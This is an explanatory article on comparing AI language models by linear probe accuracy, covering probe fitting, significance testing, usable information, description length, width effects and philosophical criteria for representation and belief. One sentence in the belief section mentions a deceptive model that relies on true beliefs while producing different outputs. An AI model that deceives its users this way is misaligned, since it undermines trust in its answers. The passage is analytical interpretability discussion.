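# Comparing AI models by linear probe accuracy on their internal representations

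## What a linear probe is and how two models are compared with one

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text or an image from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property can be almost anything people can label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or which piece stands on a given square after a series of chess moves. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries internally and to compare networks, since the same procedure works on any network whose internal numbers they can record. If a probe separates true statements from false ones more accurately on one language model than on another, this sometimes means that the model with the higher score contains more knowledge, but only if several other conditions are met.

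### Activations, layers, tokens and width

A language model predicts what text comes next by turning the text so far into numbers and doing arithmetic on them. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every list, drawing partly on the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the update to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes the lists as a channel through which the layers exchange information.

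The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Each layer has one list, or vector, for each token, and the length of a vector is the model's width. If the statement "Paris is the capital of France." makes seven tokens, counting the full stop, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 produces 84 vectors for it, or 64,512 numbers. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 224 vectors, or 917,504 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking which of these numbers, if any, relate to the statement being true.

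### How to train a probe

The experimenter first collects statements and labels each one true or false. She freezes the model, so that nothing in it changes from here on, and runs every statement through it. From each run she saves a single vector, taken at a chosen layer and a chosen token (often the last). She then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to most of the vectors and their labels. The formula is

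p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the saved vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Fitting means finding the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability overall, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction when the probe predicts whether statements are true.

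Finally, the experimenter scores the probe on held-out statements, which were not used to fit it. This step is essential because a linear fit can reproduce its training labels perfectly even if they are nonsense. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) show for an idealised case that the fit to the training labels is perfect once a vector has more numbers than there are training examples.

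The usual reference for the method is Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, but they arrange that information in a way that is easier for a linear classifier to use.

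A mass-mean probe computes w without fitting, by subtracting the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. To predict a quantity such as a position, researchers use linear regression instead of logistic regression. A nonlinear probe has at least one layer of its own between the activations and the prediction, so it can compute properties that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal.

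### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. The probe's prediction normally counts as "true" when p is above 0.5. Accuracy means little without the proportion of each label in the data. If 88% of the statements are true, a probe that always predicts "true" scores 88%.

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, but accuracy does, so the two can differ widely. For example, a probe that gives every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.2 has an AUROC of 1, but its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 50% if the labels are balanced.

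For numerical properties, the common measure is R², which equals 1 minus the probe's summed squared errors divided by the summed squared errors of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores about 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes to locate people and animals in scenes drawn in one style and tested them on scenes drawn in another. R² fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the new style, even though the probes still tracked the positions to some extent.

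### Models A and B

In an invented comparison, model A has 12 layers and a width of 768, and model B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. An experimenter trains a linear probe on each model with the same 2,000 labelled statements and tests both probes on the same 1,000 held-out statements, half of them true. The probe on A scores 88% and the probe on B scores 93%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for checking whether the five-point gap could be due to chance. For a proportion s correct out of n independent items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.03 points for A and 0.81 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.3 points. The gap is 3.8 times this standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points. If the two probes were equally good, a gap this large would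 occur roughly once in 8,000 repetitions.

That calculation discards information because it treats the two scores as unrelated, even though both probes were tested on the same statements. Suppose both probes get the same 50 statements wrong, A's probe alone gets another 70 wrong, and B's probe alone gets another 20 wrong. The standard error of the difference then drops to about 0.9 points. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test for this situation. The test considers only the 90 statements where the probes disagree, and the 70 to 20 split here is very far from even.

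Detecting a smaller difference in accuracy between two models takes more test data. Zhu and colleagues compared BERT, an early language model, with GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors, on telling past from present tense. The difference was mostly three to five points. A test set of 1,024 items was too small to detect it reliably, but 4,096 items were enough.

All of this assumes that the statements are independent, but in probing datasets they often aren't. A thousand statements built from a few dozen templates ("The city of X is in Y") provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. If the 1.3 points were tripled, the gap between A and B could easily be due to chance. Comparing more than two models also makes it more likely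 that some pair will look different by chance, since six models make fifteen pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings should correct for this and pair results item by item.

If the statements really are independent, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and the gap would probably reappear with new statements of the same kind. It could still have a cause other than a difference in the models' knowledge.

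### What else could produce the gap

Zhu and colleagues advise changing only one thing in a comparison, either the model or the probe. This is difficult with A and B because changing the model also changes the width, the number of layers and perhaps the way the text splits into tokens. The probe has to change too. A probe with 768 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 4,096 activations, and probes transfer poorly even between closely related models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal if an answer is correct, found that a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium fell to chance accuracy on the smaller GPT-2. So a probe, unlike a thermometer, must be trained separately for each model on that model's activations.

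Probe accuracy depends heavily on the layer. In *The Confidence Manifold* the best layer for the GPT-2 family was the last one, while for larger models it lay between 46% and 75% of the way up. Reading the last layer of both A and B may therefore test A at its best layer and B at a worse one. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used linear probes to compare 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fitted mass-mean probes to 1,600 sentences at a time and repeated each fit 100 times on different samples. A probe counted as successful on a test set if it clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. Success rose with model size, from 13.4% of 67 test sets for the smallest model to 94.0% for the largest. They read only the final layer, a choice they acknowledge can affect accuracy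 substantially. If large models also store grammaticality best in their middle layers, the true trend is steeper than the one they found, but nobody has shown that they do for these probes.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Li and Kim also tried the token just before a sentence goes wrong, the tokens where it goes wrong, and the final punctuation mark. As expected, probes found nothing at the token before the error. They succeeded on more test sets at the punctuation mark, but where they succeeded, they were more accurate at the error itself. Experimenters also can't assume that a probe trained at one position will work at another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probed how models resolve conflicting instructions, and probes that scored well at the position they were trained on dropped to near chance elsewhere.

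Width can raise or lower a model's score. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a network with random, untrained weights let a linear probe recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly once its vectors reached about 100 numbers, so B's extra width alone might raise its score. But a wider vector also gives the probe more weights to fit. Counting the constant, B's probe has 4,097 and A's has 769, both fitted to the same 2,000 labels. Njaradi and colleagues find that when labels are scarce and the model has had plenty of training data, the most compressed representation gives the lowest error. For some probes, width hardly matters. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reduced the activations to the 64 directions along which they varied most, and the AUROC of probes based on class averages changed by less than one point. Applying the same reduction to A and B would be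 an easy way to check whether width affects their scores.

The effect of width therefore depends on the number of labels, and a gap between two models at 2,000 labels might shrink or reverse at 20,000. There is no good formula for how many labels are enough. Zhu and colleagues calculate that about 40,000 would bring a probe on vectors of width 4,096 within five points of the best possible score. But they multiply the number of values one weight can take by the number of weights, when they should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. The corrected formula gives more than 70 million labels, which is too many to collect in practice. Plotting both models' scores against the number of labels is more informative than relying on a formula.

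Which model ranks higher can depend on the type of probe. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used several kinds of probe to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Averaged over all layers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 8-billion-parameter one. When the linear regression probe, which had performed unusually badly, was excluded, the larger model led by 0.002. In his critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov notes that rankings have often stayed the same when researchers switched to more complex probes, but that they can change under a different measure of success.

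Two possible causes lie in the text. The first is the wording around each statement. The experimenter can feed in the bare sentence, as Li and Kim did, or put a question such as "Is the following true?" before it. The question changes the activations at every later token, and this may help the probe more in one model than in the other. The second is cues in the statements themselves. If the false statements tend to be longer, or to mention more obscure places, a probe can score well without detecting truth. Both models receive the same cues, but B may preserve them in a form that is easier for a probe to pick up. The study of learners' writing concluded that its probes tended to rely on language and topic in this way.

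### Three claims the gap might support

Suppose the experimenter has dealt with all of this and B still leads by five points. People draw at least three different conclusions from such a result.

The most modest conclusion is that a linear probe can decode truth more easily from B than from A on statements like these. This nearly restates the scores, and a careful comparison can establish it. Belinkov similarly holds that relative claims about how extractable a property is can be supported, while absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations seem hard to support. A's score of 88%, five points below B's, does not show that A lacks the information behind the difference, since A may hold it in a form that no weighted sum picks up. Easier decoding also does not mean that the property accounts for more of the variation in a model's activations. Within one family of image models,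 Kutluozen and colleagues found that R² for the objects' positions rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while the share of the activations' variation that those positions accounted for fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

A stronger conclusion is that B computes something that is not evident from the input text. The two scores alone cannot show this, because part of every probe's score comes from the text and part from the probe. If a classifier that only counted words reached 93% on the same statements, B's lead over A would be no evidence of such computation. Supporting the conclusion requires baselines from simple text features, untrained networks, and control tasks, in which the labels are random and a probe can only memorise them.

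Probe accuracy is only indirect evidence for the conclusion most readers care about, that B has more information than A about which statements are true and uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will decode those as readily as anything else. To find out whether B uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes to match. They also have to compare the probe's results with B's own answers, because B could lead by five points on the probe and still answer fewer true-or-false questions correctly than A.

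## What probe accuracy measures in theory

When two modern language models process the same statement, their activations almost always contain exactly the same amount of information, in the information-theoretic sense, about whether it is true. B's five-point lead therefore suggests that this information is easier for a linear probe to extract from B's activations, not that they contain more of it.

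### Why the amount of information is the same

The standard measure is mutual information. For a label Y and an activation vector R it is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the vector R, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that has seen it. If half the statements are true, H(Y) is 1 bit. If an ideal predictor can always work out the label from R, H(Y | R) is 0 and R contains the full bit of information about the label.

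Once the weights are fixed, a network computes R from its input text X alone. By the data-processing inequality, this computation can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also assumed that a model never gives two different sentences the same activations. An ideal observer could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information about Y as the sentence does. Therefore I(Y; R) = I(Y; X) for any label and any model that meets this assumption.

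The assumption was informal in 2020. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. If the starting weights are random, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one, and training by gradient descent preserves this. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 test prompts without error from the vectors of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

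The proof also applies to untrained networks, so a network can contain information about a fact without having learned it. A predictor with complete information about geography can determine from the text that "Lyon is the capital of France" is false, and it can do so equally well from any activations that determine the text. A network with random weights therefore contains the full 1 bit, the same as A and B, even though it has learned nothing about France.

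Neuroscientists know a version of this problem, which *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes as "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. But a perfect probe would only reveal facts about language, because its score would be the same for every model that preserves all the information in its input.

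Real probes are far from perfect, as an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows. They trained deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in eleven languages, and compared the results with fastText, a table with one fixed vector per word. BERT's activations determine the word, so they cannot contain less information than the table. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for GPT-2, whose activations determine the text even though computing it from them is hard. Even with powerful probes, then, measured differences between models are differences in how easily information can be extracted.

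### An example with two bits

Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of statement. Let a be 1 if the statement contains the word "not", and let b be 1 if the claim without "not" is true. The statement is true when exactly one of a and b is 1, so its truth value is the exclusive-or of a and b.

| Statement | a | b | ab | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
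| Paris is not the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model C has the activations (a, b), and model D has (a, b, ab). If the four kinds are equally common, a logistic regression on C's activations sets both weights to zero. It gives every statement a probability of 0.5, so its AUROC is at chance. A linear boundary placed by hand could classify three of the four kinds correctly, but not all four. On D's activations, the sum a + b − 2ab equals the label in every row, so the probe classifies every statement correctly.

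D contains no more information than C, since a and b determine their product. A nonlinear probe could multiply them and would score perfectly on both models. A linear probe scores higher on D because D has already computed the product and C has not. C might still compute it in a later layer, in which case the two models could answer questions equally well.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a quantity. They replaced the ideal predictor with the best one in a stated family V, such as all logistic regressions:

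H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R)

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f(Y | R) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no vector. I_V is the usable information, or V-information. If V is the family of logistic regressions, C has 0 bits of usable information about truth and D has 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, I_V becomes ordinary mutual information, and C and D both have 1 bit.

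Computation can create usable information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the ordinary sense, but makes it far more useful to any reader who cannot break the code. They also show that for linear predictors of a numerical property, usable information equals R² multiplied by the property's variance. This variance is the same for each model being compared, so researchers who compare models by R² are already comparing usable information, up to a constant factor.

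With balanced true-or-false labels, an experimenter can estimate the usable information in bits as 1 minus the average −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the correct label on held-out statements. Suppose model A's probe is right 88% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 88%. The estimate is then 0.47 bits. If model B's probe is right 93% of the time and always gives its answer 93%, the estimate for B is 0.63 bits. But if B's probe is still right 93% of the time and always gives its answer 99.9%, its estimate falls to 0.30 bits, and B ranks below A despite its higher accuracy.

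In the last case, the error comes from how the probe was fitted. Shrinking the probe's weights would make it less confident without changing any of its answers, so the family contains a better predictor than the one the experimenter found. This error is more likely for wide models, because their probes can often fit the training labels perfectly. When that happens, logistic regression without a penalty keeps increasing the weights, which makes the probe more confident. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so both measures are worth checking.

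*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the measure, because it puts many different comparisons on one scale of bits. The paper also restates a version for single examples, which is negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input. Applying that version to A and B would show which statements B's lead comes from.

### Description length

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that usable information does not account for how many labels a probe needs. It depends only on the best predictor in the family, even if finding that predictor would take a million examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that does account for the number of labels.

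They imagine that Alice has a list of labelled examples and that Bob has the same activations without the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them had the same trained probe, a label to which it gave probability p would cost −log₂ p bits. Bob has no such probe, so the two build one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price, log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online code length:

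L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A shorter code means that the probe learned the labels more accurately, or from fewer examples, or both.

The following invented figures show how this could change the comparison of A and B on 2,000 labels.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits for A | Bits for B |
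|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | none | 125 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 labels | 100 | 125 |
| 251–500 | 250 labels | 175 | 240 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 labels | 300 | 400 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 labels | 550 | 500 |
| Total | | 1,250 | 1,390 |

B's probe learns slowly at first, perhaps because it has more weights to fit, but by the last block it is better than A's, at 0.50 bits per label against 0.55. B would therefore rank first if only the final probes were compared, but A has the shorter total code length. If both probes stayed at these rates, B's total would match A's after another 2,800 labels. Because a ranking by code length depends on the size of the dataset, the code length for each block is worth publishing along with the total.

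Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an early language model, with a nonlinear probe for parts of speech. On the lowest layer, which has one fixed vector per word, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real task and 96.3% on a control task in which every word had a random tag. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the layer encoded random tags better than parts of speech. The code lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the random tags were much harder to learn. For the two upper layers, the order by accuracy changed with the random seed, but the code lengths remained clearly different.

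*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) used the online code to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. All three have 12 layers and a width of 768, but BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect words that another network had replaced. The paper scored each model by its compression (the code length without a probe divided by the online code length) at its best layer.

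ELECTRA had the highest compression on all five tasks. Its lead was large on coreference, which is deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing (5.88, against 4.58 for BERT and 3.97 for XLNet), and negligible on recognising names (16.88 against BERT's 16.87). BERT had higher compression than XLNet on all five tasks, but XLNet had a higher F1, an accuracy-like score, on coreference and on relations between entities. The difference in ranking could equally come from the choice of measure or the choice of layers, because the F1 scores used a weighted mixture of all the layers and the compression scores used the best single layer. Fayyaz and colleagues note that XLNet tends to do better than BERT after further training on practical tasks, despite its lower compression of linguistic labels.

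### Conditional probing

Experimenters usually subtract the score of a probe on a simple baseline, such as a table of word vectors, to account for what the words alone would reveal. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. Activations could, for example, encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are unambiguous, these activations would score below the word table, even though they supply exactly the information the table lacks.

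Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe sees the baseline vector Z joined to the activations R, and the other sees Z joined to zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

I_V(R → Y | Z) = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | Z, R),

which is what the activations add to the baseline for predictors in V. On ELMo, the first contextual layer led the second by 0.04 bits on parts of speech under the subtraction method, and by only 0.02 bits under conditional probing. About half of the apparent difference was information that the word vectors already made available and that the second layer had made harder to read. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors could not supply lasted much longer.

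Similarly, B's probe may be more accurate than A's only because B preserves the identity of each word in an easily readable form and A does not. Conditioning both probes on the same external table of word vectors would remove that advantage.

The formula can also use one model's activations as the baseline for the other, although Hewitt and colleagues did not use it that way. In the two-bit example, D adds 1 bit to C, and C adds nothing to D. For A and B, both quantities could be positive, meaning that each model makes some information easy to read that the other does not, which a five-point gap in accuracy cannot show. However, joining the vectors gives the probe even more weights to fit.

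### Width and Cover's counting theorem

All of these measures depend on the family of probes, which changes with width. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem lets us calculate how much freedom the extra weights give a probe on B.

There are 2^N ways to assign two labels to N points. Cover and Efron state that if the points are in general position in d dimensions, meaning that they have no special alignments, a linear boundary through the origin can produce exactly C(N, d) of these labellings. The count is

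C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum, for k from 0 to d − 1, of the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1].

A probe's constant term acts as one extra dimension, so d is 769 for A and 4,097 for B. When N is no larger than d, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. B's probe can therefore fit any labels on the 2,000 training statements, including the results of 2,000 coin flips. A's probe can fit fewer than one labelling in 10^24, and the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* is consistent with this. A probe can fit exactly half of the labellings when N = 2d, which is 1,538 statements for A and 8,194 for B. Around that point, the fraction it can fit falls from almost all to almost none. Real activations often lie close to a smaller number of dimensions, so these figures overstate how freely a probe can fit labels in practice.

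Zhu and colleagues expect most probes to reach almost perfect training accuracy. Being able to fit any labels does not raise held-out accuracy in the same way. After training on coin flips, B's probe will be right only half the time on new statements, because the new coin flips are independent of the old ones. Fitting noise can also lower accuracy on real labels by moving the probe's boundary away from where it should be.

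The exception is when held-out examples resemble training examples in ways that let a probe score well by memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues describe the extreme case, a probe for word labels that has no learned weights. It gives each word the label it had in training, and gives unseen words the most common label. If 10% of the test words are new and the most common label is wrong for 80% of those, this probe scores 92% even on random labels.

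Truth datasets can have the same weakness. If most statements about Lyon are false in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by associating Lyon with false statements, and a wider model lets it memorize more such cities. Putting all statements about a city in the same set removes this advantage. Cues such as length or phrasing are harder to control for because they can carry over to statements about new cities.

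Width can also raise held-out accuracy without any memorising. The additional activations may be additional features, like the product ab in model D. Kutluozen and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random weights can supply such features. A careful split will not remove this gain, because the usable information has really increased, but the increase may not come from anything the model learned in training.

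Reducing both models' representations to the same number of dimensions, by a method that ignores the labels, gives their probes equal freedom to fit the labels. At 256 dimensions, both have the same number of separable labelings under Cover's theorem. However, the reduction discards information, and it discards more from B, which keeps 6% of its dimensions, than from A, which keeps 33%. The usual method, principal component analysis, also discards directions with little variation, and truth may lie along one of them.

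Fayyaz and colleagues also reduced their vectors to 256 dimensions, but they trained the reduction together with the probe. This was harmless because their three models had equal width. With A and B, the reducing step for B would have about five times as many weights, so B's probe would still have more freedom to fit the data. If B leads at full width and also after both models' vectors are reduced to several shared sizes without using the labels, its width is an unlikely explanation. If the lead disappears after the reduction, the result is harder to interpret, because the reduction may have removed either the probe's ability to memorise or the truth direction.

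### The case for linear probes

If scores depend on the family of probes, experimenters need a reason to choose linear probes. Linear probes take little compute to train, and they are less able to memorise than nonlinear probes on the same activations. A stronger reason is that parts of the network also apply linear operations to activations. The last step of a language model, the unembedding, multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to give every candidate next token a score. A linear probe on the last layer performs the same kind of operation.

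Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) generalise the point in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They measure what a component could extract from the activations by using a probe of the same form as that component. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences. They estimated that a sentence contains 31.2 bits about its structure, and by the data-processing argument this figure is the same for all their models. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. This ranking has a clear meaning because it compares how much an attention head could extract from each model, but the figures are only upper limits on what the models' own heads extract. When they replaced the trained probe with BERT's actual attention heads,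 none produced anything close to the correct structure.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) go further in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* and argue that the architecture of transformers makes linear structure necessary. They call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and its value can be recovered by a linear function of the output of the unembedding or another linear component. They prove that every communicable feature occupies the same subspace of the activations in every context. If the value equals w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is a fixed vector, then activations with the same value can differ only in directions at right angles to w, so the information lies along w.

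The theorem is correct but too weak to support the argument, because the definition of "communicable" already includes linear decodability. It doesn't establish that truth, or any other property, is communicable in a given model. A property can also be communicable without any component of the model using it. The unembedding has one row for each of tens of thousands of tokens, many more than the model's width, so a linear function of its output can generally reproduce any linear probe. A property that some probe decodes exactly then counts as communicable.

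Their own results also suggest that factors other than architecture matter. In one test they took the vector for a class name, such as "mammal", and checked whether descriptions of members of that class pointed in the same direction. With six classes of animal and the best attention head in each model, this worked for 84% of descriptions in LLaMA3-8B and 25% in GPT-2 Small, compared with 17% for guessing. Both models have the linear components that the theorem requires, so the difference must come from something else, such as size or training.

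Saurez and colleagues replaced a small transformer's linear unembedding with a nonlinear one and trained the model to do division modulo 97. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In the runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded. This supports the idea that a linear readout encourages a network to store information linearly. It also means that two networks can do a task equally well but have very different linear probe accuracies.

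Ordinary language models also read their activations nonlinearly. Each layer passes them through a small nonlinear network, and attention heads compute their weights by multiplying functions of two vectors together. Saurez and colleagues accept that features read by attention heads in this way may not have the linear structure they describe. The case for linear probes is therefore strongest at the last layer, and for whatever the model is about to write. If the prompt asks for "true" or "false" as the next word, the model's answer has to be linearly readable there, whether or not it is correct. After a bare statement, the next word need not depend on whether the statement is true, so the unembedding doesn't guarantee that its truth is linearly readable. In the middle layers, where probes on larger models often do best, A could store truth in a form that only its own nonlinear components can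 read, and score five points below B while passing on just as much information about truth.

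## When decodable information counts as knowledge: the philosophical arguments

Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity much as AI researchers train probes on activations, and they face the same difficulty interpreting the results. Many neuroscientists have reasoned that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this claim the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

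### The decoder's dictum

The argument for the dictum resembles the argument for linear probes. Neurons have to read the signals of earlier neurons, and a neuron that adds up weighted inputs does roughly what a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can extract the information, then presumably the brain can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier may work like the brain's own readout and still rely on different information, because it will use any difference between the experimental conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use.

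One of their examples is a brain-scanning study in which a classifier for visual motion reached 86% accuracy on V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and 65% on V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. The higher score for V1 appears to come from a bias in its responses that V5/MT+ lacks. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one as the brain's motion area. Inferring from probe scores that one AI model knows more than another relies on the same reasoning.

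Low scores can also mislead. In macaques, a classifier using scans of certain face-selective areas could not identify which face the animal was seeing, even though single-cell recordings showed that those areas strongly represent identity.

Part of the trouble is that the scanner averages over many neurons at each point. Researchers who probe a language model record every activation exactly, so they will not miss a signal for that reason. But their probes can just as easily rely on differences that the model does not use.

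### Harding's criteria for representation

Some philosophers hold that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that such theories make probes relevant to whether language models represent the world. But by Pimentel and colleagues' argument, even an untrained network carries all the information about truth that its input contains, so this standard cannot rank two models. Most accounts therefore require more than carrying information. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, for example, requires internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that take part in processes serving some task.

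Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns requirements of this kind into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

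A probe that does well enough on held-out inputs establishes Information. To test Use, the experimenter edits the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties predict nearly what they did before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular moves both probabilities to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit probably disturbed some other property.

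To test for Misrepresentation, researchers correct the activations instead. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

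Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and does not present them as necessary and sufficient conditions. The evidence for each criterion comes in degrees, and every verdict is relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this relativity for Harding's practical purposes but holds that a general account should avoid it. It also drops the Misrepresentation criterion because it finds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

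Anyone comparing models has reason to keep both features. Tying representation to a task prevents a result about answering questions from being read as a claim about everything the model does. And if activations can misrepresent, then for some of the 7% of statements that B's probe gets wrong, the probe may be correctly reading B's mistake.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when an internal signal for truth should count as a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

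Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on statements where the model can be expected to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is not enough by itself. Test statements have to be settled facts, and for these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, so an accurate probe may be detecting one of those instead. Some probes that scored well on plain statements failed once negated ones were added.

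Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent. If a probe shows strong belief that Paris is in France, it should show strong disbelief that Paris is not in France, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". Coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. For example, we know the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But properties other than truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, can also be coherent.

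Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. A signal would fail this requirement if true statements about cities lay in one direction and true statements about numbers in the opposite one. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model could track truth piecemeal, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs on a new subject. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* argues that a network may contain several formats of representation at once, which is a reason to take piecemeal tracking seriously.

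For a signal to count as used, the model must rely on it as it would rely on a belief. This is harder to test than whether a model uses grammatical number, because true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, yet the two models produce different outputs.

Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's Information and Use. Misrepresentation needs no separate standard, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one incorrectly. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in Harding's list.

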